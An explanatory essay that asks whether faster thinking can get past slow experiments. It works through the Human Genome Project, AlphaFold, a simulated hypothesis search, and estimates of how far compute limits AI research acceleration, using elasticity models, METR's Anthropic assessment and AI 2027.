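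But they argue that a fast thinker would work on the bottleneck instead of waiting for it. Sometimes old data contain the answer. Einstein's general relativity explained a long-known oddity in Mercury's orbit. This was good evidence for the theory before astronomers tested it during the 1919 eclipse by measuring how far the Sun bends starlight.

A fast thinker could also replace one slow test with several quick ones. If a quick test is right 80% of the time, the majority of five such tests is right 94% of the time, as long as their mistakes are independent. Or it could run many experiments at once and separate the results afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ordering a single bacterium that makes every drug a researcher wants to try, instead of ordering each drug separately. When failure is expensive, engineers can build something that works whichever theory is true. For example, they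 built an early GPS satellite that could run with or without Einstein's correction to its clock.

The Einstein example is less clear than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. They say the test took eight years, but Einstein finished the theory in 1915, less than four years before the 1919 eclipse. His prediction in 1911, eight years before the eclipse, gave only half the correct bending of starlight. He found the mistake by thinking further, which supports their argument, but anyone who had trusted the 1911 figure without a test would have been wrong.

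Working on the bottleneck takes thought too, so it may be worthwhile only for a fast thinker. Suppose a laboratory needs 2 years of thinking and 10 years of measuring samples by hand. It could instead design a robot that measures five times as fast, but this would take another 15 years of thinking, plus 3 years to build and test the robot. (These numbers are invented.) If *D* is the extra thinking, *B* the time to build the robot and *k* the factor by which it speeds up the measurements, the project takes

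T = (C + D)/s + B + E/k

| Speed-up | Years by hand | Years with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 22 |
| 2 | 11 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 |

At normal thinking speed, designing the robot would waste time. Above three times normal speed, it saves time, and the laboratory can finish sooner than Amdahl's law would allow if it kept measuring by hand. But if the robot took 8 years to build and test, no speed-up in thinking would make it worthwhile, and Kelly would be right about this laboratory.

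### The plan to read three billion letters

Yudkowsky and Soares give the Human Genome Project as a real example of people working on their bottlenecks. The project set out in 1990 to read human DNA, a sequence of about three billion chemical letters. They say it finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and that "most of the genome was mapped in the final two years" with better methods and equipment.

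Collins, Morgan and Patrinos recall in *The Human Genome Project* that in 1988 a committee recommended a 15-year project costing about $200 million a year. In the mid-1980s the best-equipped laboratories could read about 1,000 letters of DNA a day. At that rate, one laboratory would have needed about 8,200 years to read every letter of the genome once.

The project used Sanger sequencing, in which a chemical reaction copies a piece of DNA many times and stops the copies at different letters. A machine then sorts the copies by length and reads the last letter of each. One reading covers only about 500 letters, so researchers had to cut the DNA into overlapping pieces, read each region several times and use computers to fit the pieces together.

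The project's scientists spent the early years mapping the genome, improving their methods and reading smaller genomes, such as those of yeast and a worm. By October 1998, eight years into the project, they had finished about 6% of the human sequence.

| Date | Read at least in draft | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| February 1999 | less than 15% | – |
| November 1999 | about a third | – |
| March 2000 | about two-thirds | – |
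| June 2000 | about 90% | 24% |
| Late 2001 | 97% | 55% |
| April 2003 | 99% | 99% |

The 2003 figure covers only the part of the genome that contains genes. *Contemplating the End of the Beginning* (Collins, 2001) gives the progress up to March 2000, when public databases held two billion letters. Walgate's *Public or private?* reports that only 24% had reached the final standard of 99.99% accuracy when the draft came out in June 2000. The 2001 figures are from Maher's *A Flood in Genomics*. Some reports from the time seem to disagree because they count different things. Nextgov's *Crunching through the human genome* (2000) puts progress at the end of 1999 at only 15%, apparently because it leaves out the draft.

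### Checking the claim

According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), the project finished two and a half years before its deadline at the end of 2005. It cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, compared with a planned $3 billion.

The saving is less certain than the date. The annual figures in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* total about $3.8 billion for 1988 to 2003, not adjusted for inflation and excluding other countries' spending. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project* says that precise accounting was difficult and that the true cost was probably close to $3 billion. Most of that money wasn't spent on reading human DNA, since the budget also covered other species, new technology and research on ethics.

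Most of the genome was "mapped in the final two years" if "mapped" means sequenced to the final standard. Researchers finished about two-thirds of the sequence to that standard after early 2001. But they had read about 90% of it in draft by June 2000, nearly three years before the project ended. They had met their targets for the maps themselves, which recorded the positions of known landmarks in the DNA, by October 1998.

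The draft sequence is the more impressive example of speeding up. Its coverage of the genome rose from about 10% to more than 90% in roughly fifteen months. By January 2000 the project's centres were together reading 1,000 letters of DNA a second, fast enough to read the whole genome once in five weeks.

### What changed in 1999

Much of the increase came from new machines. Older machines sorted DNA in a flat slab of gel that someone had to prepare, while the new ones used thin tubes called capillaries and needed much less attention. The centres began installing them in June 1999, and output rose about eightfold in eight months. The machines worked badly at first, and in September the project was well behind schedule. An engineer who thought faster might have repaired the faults sooner, but would still have had to run the machines to find them.

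Methods had been improving for years. Better enzymes and dyes made each reading more reliable, robots took over much of the preparation, and software estimated how likely each letter was to be wrong. Collins and colleagues also credit better organization. At first everyone in a laboratory did everything, but the centres later hired specialists for each part of the work.

The leaders also changed the plan. At a meeting in Houston in February 1999, Collins proposed reading 90% of the genome in draft by spring 2000, 18 months ahead of schedule. He had estimated that the five largest centres could make 36 million readings a year. With 500 letters per reading and a quarter of the readings failing, this would give 13.5 billion letters, enough to cover the genome 4.5 times. An experiment the summer before had shown that scientists could answer most of their questions with a draft.

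Genome scientists had already considered starting with a draft in 1995, but decided it was premature, partly because they hadn't yet shown that they could finish the sequence to a high standard, and partly because methods were still changing quickly. By 1999 they had that evidence and were about to get the machines. Someone who thought of the draft ten times faster would probably still have had to wait for both.

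### Money and a rival

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, later named Celera, that would sequence the genome within three years. BioWorld gives the planned investment as $200 million. The day after the company was formed, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, said it would pay for a third of the public project's sequencing instead of a sixth. Sanger Centre's *Wellcome Trust Announces Major Increase in Human Genome Sequencing* (1998) puts the extra money at £110 million over seven years. Sanger Centre's *UK & America accelerate Human Genome Project for year 2000* (1999) reports that in 1999 the Trust released £48 million for a single year, partly so that the centre could hire more staff.

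Celera cut up the whole genome at once and used computers to reassemble it, while the public project mapped large pieces first. Weitzman's *The Celera paper* reports that the company finished its sequencing in nine months with 300 machines. Celera also used the public project's data, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two methods.

People disagreed about how much the race mattered. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Human Genome Project ahead of schedule*, the public project's leaders credited their own efficiency when they brought the deadline forward, but some researchers thought competition was also responsible. Collins accepts that the rivalry was an extra incentive but denies that the project had been relaxed before. As its leader, he had an obvious reason to say so. Either view is hard to test, because Celera appeared at about the same time as the new machines, and Perkin-Elmer's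 instrument business sold them to both sides.

A rough calculation separates the effect of spending from that of cheaper sequencing. In October 1998 the project could finish about 90 million letters a year at around 50 cents each. Collins and colleagues report that by November 2002 it could finish about 1,400 million a year at 9 cents each.

| | 1998 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters finished per year | 90 million | 1,400 million | 16 times as many |
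| Cost per letter | 50 cents | 9 cents | 5.6 times cheaper |
| Cost of a year at full capacity | $45 million | $126 million | 2.8 times as much |

The 16-fold rise in output is the product of cheaper sequencing and extra spending. On this measure, cheaper sequencing mattered twice as much.

Sequencing became cheaper partly through ideas and partly through equipment, which are hard to separate because a capillary machine combines the two. Scientists and engineers spent much of the 1990s turning the idea of capillary sequencing into a reliable product, so faster thinking could have produced the machines sooner, perhaps by years. Once the machines existed, the project's speed depended mainly on how many the centres could buy and keep running. The work was also extremely easy to divide, and 20 centres in six countries eventually shared it.

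### The part nobody could read

The sequence that researchers declared complete in 2003 covered 92% of the genome and had fewer than 400 gaps. *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* had explained in 1998 that "complete" would mean the DNA that existing technology could copy and read.

The missing 8% was mostly repetitive. When the same sequence occurs thousands of times in a row, readings of 500 letters all look alike, and a computer can't determine where each one belongs. In 2003, neither buying more machines of the same kind nor thinking harder about their data would have helped.

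Later machines could read tens of thousands of letters at once, enough to span many repeats. The Telomere-to-Telomere consortium used them to fill the remaining gaps and announced the result on 31 March 2022. Even that genome had no Y chromosome, because the cells it came from didn't contain one. Researchers published a complete Y in 2023, 33 years after the project began.

### Predicting instead of measuring

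Sometimes researchers can replace a slow measurement with a calculation. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In 1937 Max Perutz began studying haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and he didn't have its structure until 1959.

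In a 2020 test, DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. The test used structures that weren't yet public, so AlphaFold couldn't have learned the answers in advance. A prediction usually takes minutes or hours. By 2022 DeepMind had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times the number laboratories had ever measured.

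Kelly had quoted a prediction about protein folding as an example of thinkism. AlphaFold is a weaker reply to him than it looks, because it learned from about 170,000 measured structures, which scientists had been collecting in a public database since 1971. At just one month each, those structures would have taken about 14,000 years of laboratory work. AlphaFold also compares each protein with its relatives in other species, using the huge collections of DNA sequences that cheap sequencing made possible. A very fast thinker in 1971 would have had almost none of this data.

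AlphaFold's success supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point that old data can contain answers nobody has extracted yet. It also suggests that this is likely to work when, as with proteins, scientists have measured the same kind of thing many thousands of times in a standard form, and new cases mostly follow the same patterns as old ones.

### What still needs an experiment in 2026

Researchers in 2026 still measure protein structures, especially for proteins that move between several shapes or have few known relatives. They also need experiments to find out what a protein does in a living body. A predicted structure can help a chemist design a molecule that fits the protein, but it doesn't show whether blocking the protein will help a patient, so AI-designed drugs still go through trials.

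Ageing, one of Kelly's examples, is harder to predict than protein folding because nobody has a comparable collection of results, covering thousands of treatments that did or didn't extend human life. Each new result could take decades. Researchers can learn faster from mice or worms, which live much shorter lives, but a treatment that works in worms may do nothing for people.

Fusion has a similar problem. Simulations can rule out many bad reactor designs, but a power plant needs materials that can survive years of neutron bombardment. Engineers can use a stronger beam to do the same damage sooner, but they then have to check that fast damage has the same effects as slow damage.

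### A simulated search for good ideas

The genome project had to read every letter, so nobody could save much time by choosing cleverly which to read next. Most research is different because scientists have many possible experiments, and most of them lead nowhere.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) uses a computer simulation to study how much a smarter researcher gains from choosing better experiments. The simulated researcher has 100 hypotheses, some already confirmed at the start. Each of the others may lead to an improvement, and some can't be tested until others have succeeded. The pool can also contain duds, which never lead to anything.

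The researcher's intelligence, β, is the chance of picking the best hypothesis available rather than picking at random. Luuk gave an ordinary researcher a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a β of 0.9. Every test takes the same time for both. Luuk ran each version 100 times and recorded how long the researchers took to find all the improvements they could.

| Version | Ordinary researcher | Superintelligent researcher | Advantage |
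|---|---|---|---|
| No added duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 times |
| Three duds for every real hypothesis | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 times |
| Nine duds for every real hypothesis | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Nine duds, and each test takes 100 times as long | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |

The first two versions differ only in the number of duds. In the other two, less is also known at the start, and the hypotheses affect one another more.

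Adding three duds for every real hypothesis raises the superintelligent researcher's advantage from 1.8 to 7.5 times, because it slows the ordinary researcher much more. The ordinary researcher picks at random, so most picks are now duds and the work takes more than four times as long. The superintelligent researcher's time rises only slightly, from 12.2 to 13.1 units.

If a share *r* of the pool is worth testing, the chance of picking something useful is

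β + (1 − β)r

When half the pool is useful, the chance of picking a useful hypothesis is 95% for the superintelligent researcher and 55% for the ordinary one, a ratio of 1.7. When only 5% is useful, the chances are 90.5% and 14.5%, a ratio of 6.2. The ratio cannot exceed 9, because the ordinary researcher picks the best hypothesis one time in ten, however few are useful.

The limit of 9 is 0.9 divided by 0.1, two numbers that Luuk chose, so it isn't an estimate of how much better a real AI would be. The simulation also doesn't explain how the superintelligent researcher knows which hypothesis is best before testing it. β represents the quality of thinking, not its speed. Thinking takes no time in the simulation, so a researcher who thought faster but chose no better hypotheses would gain nothing.

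Luuk describes the fixed test time as the model's strongest assumption. He argues that a new way of testing also needs slow tests before anyone can trust it, but accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster. This happened in the genome project, where the new machines took a few months to work properly and then sped up everything that followed. The simulation can't settle Kelly's argument with Yudkowsky and Soares because it assumes that the researcher can't shorten the experiments.

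Within that assumption, it does show that a researcher can be much faster than another and still make slow progress. When each test takes 100 times as long, the superintelligent researcher is 8.9 times as fast as the ordinary one but needs 979 units of time. Even a researcher who always picked the best hypothesis would need 902. An ordinary researcher with quick tests needs only about 90.

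## AI research: when computing power sets the pace

AI experiments are computer programs, so researchers can test an idea for a better training method by writing code and running it, without waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover. If faster thinking can avoid long waits in any field outside pure mathematics, it should do so in this one. But a serious experiment can occupy thousands of expensive chips for days, and no company has as many chips as its researchers would like.

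### Why digital experiments take time

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. An Nvidia H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 50,000 of them would take 58 days to do 10²⁶ operations. Researchers therefore test most ideas at a much smaller scale. A run a thousand times smaller takes 1,000 chips about three days, so a company with 10,000 chips for research could do about 1,250 such runs a year. If its staff and AI agents came up with a hundred ideas a day, it could test one in 29.

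Buying more chips lets a company run more experiments, but it can shorten each one only so far. Training changes a model in many small steps. A company can split the work within a step across many chips, but the steps have to happen in order because each one starts from the result of the last.

AI agents also need chips to think. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four things that could hold back AI research: human labour, and computing power for experiments, for running the agents, and for training new models. An agent that spends longer planning an experiment may be using chips that could have run the experiment.

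### What OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how well agents do the research tasks that OpenAI staff give them. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long it estimates a person would need, and counts a task as a success if the agent finishes it without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

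| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents between March and October. If they had learned to hand over only suitable tasks, the success rate would have risen even if the agents had not improved. If they had started handing over harder tasks, the figures would understate how much the agents improved.

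Doubling the success rate less than doubles the speed of research. Suppose half of a researcher's 40-hour week consists of tasks like these, and agents complete 46% of that half. The researcher saves about 9 hours and gets through the week's work 1.3 times as fast. If checking the agents' work takes 2 hours, the figure falls to 1.2, and the researcher may still have to wait for chips.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports on earlier OpenAI data, in which the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. The increase went along with greater use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But the company's computing power had also grown substantially, so it's hard to tell how many of the extra experiments came from agents. High-level planning was still a small part of what the agents did.

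Low success rates can also make agents look less useful than they are, because an agent that fails to finish a task alone may still write most of the code. The essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that, for now, AI speeds up research best by working with people and shortening the time between trying an idea and learning from it.

In a hypothetical survey, OpenAI's median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents. If 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without, each person with agents is about 1.7 times as productive. Surveys like this can be badly wrong, though. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower, partly because they weren't used to working with it.

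### Labour and computing power as ingredients

Economists often describe research as a process that turns labour *L* and computing power *K* into output *Y*. A common formula is

Y = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *a* is the weight given to labour, and ρ sets how well one ingredient can replace the other. Labour includes work by people and AI. A hundred copies working at normal speed count the same as one mind working a hundred times as fast, although in practice the copies may do less.

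Two inputs are substitutes if more of one largely makes up for a shortage of the other, as with buses and trains for a city's commuters. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like taxis and taxi drivers. In AI research, labour and computing power are substitutes if careful thought can replace many experiments by showing which ones are worth running. They are complements if every promising idea needs a large test.

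Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Labour and computing power are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The table assumes equal weights (*a* = 0.5), with *L* starting at 1 and *K* fixed at 1.

| ρ | σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour | Labour needed for 10 times the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
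| 0.5 | 2 | 30 times | no limit | 28 times |
| 0 | 1 | 10 times | no limit | 100 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times | about 810 times |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | impossible |

(The formula can't be used directly when ρ is 0, but as ρ approaches 0 it becomes Y = L^a × K^(1−a), known as the Cobb–Douglas function.)

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, which leaves only the computing term and limits output to (1 − a)^(1/ρ) × K. A slightly negative ρ still allows a large gain. At ρ = −0.2, the limit is more than 30 times the starting speed of research, but getting close to it would take an enormous amount of labour.

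Some research tasks may also remain beyond AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves that this creates another limit, which applies even with unlimited computing power. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, people supply labour *L*, and the tasks are complements with elasticity σ, research capacity can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.5, the limit is 100 times what the people could do alone. At 95%, it is 400 times. The limit therefore quadruples if AI learns to do half of the remaining human tasks, while extra chips don't raise it. If σ were 0, the limit at 90% would be 10 times, as in Amdahl's law.

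Jones (2025) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. The same AI could therefore speed up software design much more than cancer research.

### Two estimates that disagree

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, that suggests computing power and researchers are substitutes.

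This simple measure gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ. But leading models also grew much larger, so a realistic experiment needed more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the size of its leading models, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

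Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper, wages stay the same, and a company buys 50 times as much computing power per researcher. It now spends five times as much on chips per researcher, so it seems to be replacing labour with computing power. But if its leading model has also become 50 times larger, each researcher can run only as many full-sized experiments as before, and each experiment costs five times as much. The company has kept paying for the same number despite the higher price, which suggests that researchers can't do without them. (These numbers are invented.)

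The answer therefore depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models. If they do so well, researchers can test their ideas with little computing power, and the higher estimate is more relevant. If many improvements work in small models but fail in large ones, the lower estimate is closer to the truth. AI could also change the answer by getting better at predicting from small tests what will work in large models.

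Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways.

| Data used | σ for computing power | σ for full-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method of pricing computing power | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 2.58 is above 1 and 0.89 is below it. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise output about 35 times at 2.58 and 7 times at 0.89. The uncertainty around 0.89 includes 1, so we can't conclude from it that labour and computing power are complements. But the higher estimate does depend on how one sets the price of a chip.

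The lower estimate has a more serious weakness. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, a figure taken from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of full-sized experiments a company can run never changes, which is one of the things the analysis is supposed to measure. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio changed much. Their staff numbers also include people who don't do research.

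### What happened at Anthropic

The data stop in 2024, before AI agents did much research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines internal evidence from the company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the researchers spent 11 weeks reviewing test results, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

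METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and was 1.4 times with other companies' models included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

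Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR's researchers note that much of the redacted evidence could be read in more than one way.

In a personal analysis that some colleagues at METR disagree with, Kwa (2026) used code output to estimate how much productivity had risen. Anthropic's contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. If coding had taken up half of their time and nothing else got faster, the Cobb–Douglas function implies that their productivity rose by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5, because AI tends to write longer programs for the same job and people also write code they don't really need.

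To estimate the pace of research as a whole, Kwa borrowed a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

With computing power held constant, researchers who are 2.5 times as productive make research go about 1.7 times as fast. To double its speed, they would need to be about 3.5 times as productive.

If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it makes research about 1.8 times as fast, which fits Kwa's estimate fairly well. This is evidence against an elasticity of exactly zero, because at zero, extra labour alone would have achieved nothing. But METR's result concerns training compute, and Anthropic may also have had more computing power for experiments.

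The result also doesn't show which of the higher elasticities is right. With equal weights, tripling labour makes research 1.5 times as fast if ρ is −1, and 1.9 times as fast if ρ is 0.5. Both fit easily within METR's range. The difference becomes obvious only with much larger increases in labour. A hundredfold increase makes research 2 times as fast if ρ is −1, and 30 times as fast if ρ is 0.5. A company could therefore see AI speed up its research for a year or two and still be close to a limit.

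METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop better AI systems, could be less than a year away. This conclusion requires extending the trend beyond the range in which anyone has observed the effects of computing power.

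### Forecasts of much faster research

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, distinguishes the number of AI copies from their thinking speed. In March 2027, its fictional AI company runs 200,000 copies of a coding agent, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. The copies do the work of 1.5 million such coders at normal speed, but algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI.

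By September the company has 300,000 copies of a better agent, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, so nearly a year passes for them every week. Algorithms now improve 50 times as fast, and would improve faster still if the company weren't short of computing power for experiments, so the scenario does account for the bottleneck. But since March the labour has increased about tenfold and the acceleration more than twelvefold, even though bottlenecks should have made the acceleration grow more slowly than the labour. Much of the gain presumably comes from the quality of the labour, because the September agent is better at AI research than any human and would choose better experiments.

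William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They calculate that the amount of thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount done by people. Once AI does as much thinking as people do, the combined total will start to grow far more quickly.

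This argument is about labour, but progress also depends on computing power. With computing power fixed, the formula implies that a tenfold speed-up would take 28 times the labour if ρ were 0.5, and that no amount of labour would be enough if ρ were −1. If labour and computing power both grew tenfold, output would grow tenfold whatever ρ was. Kwa puts the growth of computing power at threefold a year, which would make it tenfold in just over two years. Progress could still be slower, because ideas may become harder to find. Forethought's forecast also covers all technology, including medicines that have to go through trials.

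Critics who emphasize computing power doubt that this growth will last. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in computing power also drives better algorithms. In this model, AI can't set off an explosion through software alone, so progress in algorithms would slow if companies slowed their spending on chips.

Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in what models can do, but he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because a company can use its chips to find a more efficient method and then train a model without an enormous final run. The success of better algorithms is therefore weak evidence that researchers could have found them with fewer chips.

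Naam criticizes *AI 2027* on different grounds. Its original scenario predicted that agents would complete tasks, at 80% success, about 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal data showed. Mowshowitz interprets METR's assessment to mean that acceleration at Anthropic is several months ahead of the same scenario. Both could be right, since agents that can't finish long tasks alone can still make researchers much faster.

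Even the meaning of "faster" can cause confusion. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR and its partners, defined a threefold acceleration by the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. But some of the forecasters seem to have understood it differently.

### Can a shortage of chips stop a project?

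If a shortage of chips only limits how fast research goes, it delays a goal without making it impossible. Whitfill and Wu's model describes how the quality of algorithms, *A*, improves:

dA/dt = θA^φ F^λ

*F* is the combined effort from labour and computing power, θ is a constant, and λ allows for researchers getting in one another's way. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. When labour and computing power are complements and the number of chips is fixed, *F* has an upper limit. Whitfill and Wu show that algorithms then improve explosively only if φ is above 1. They consider such a φ implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

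But algorithms keep improving even without an explosion. Suppose φ is 0.5, λ is 1, and algorithms start at a quality of 1 and improve at a rate of 1 per year. After *t* years their quality is (1 + t/2)², which eventually passes any goal. Suppose also that ρ is −1 and the weights are equal, so that unlimited thinking can only double the effort. (These numbers are invented.)

| Improvement needed | Years at normal thinking speed | Years with unlimited thinking and the same chips |
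|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 times | 18 | 9 |
| 1,000 times | 61 | 31 |
| 10,000 times | 198 | 99 |

If the funding lasts 40 years, the first two goals are possible at normal speed, and the last is impossible at any speed. The thousandfold improvement is possible only with the extra thinking. Even when computing power limits the gain to a factor of two, that gain can decide whether the researchers finish.

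The same project could also finish if the researchers thought at normal speed but had more chips. With three times as much labour and three times as much computing power, it would take about 20 years. Tripling computing power alone would make research 1.5 times as fast and cut the time to 41 years, just past the deadline.

If the money instead pays for a fixed number of chip-hours, it runs out sooner when the work goes faster, like the editor's grant for a fixed amount of thinking. Extra thought then helps only if it makes each experiment more useful.

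Some goals may also depend on a single large experiment. If an ability appears only in models that take 10²⁸ operations to train, a company that can afford only 10²⁶ won't see it, no matter how many small runs it does. An algorithm a hundred times as efficient could close the gap, but researchers might be unable to test it at full size until they had the chips. Cheaper chips could eventually make the run affordable, if the company could wait that long.
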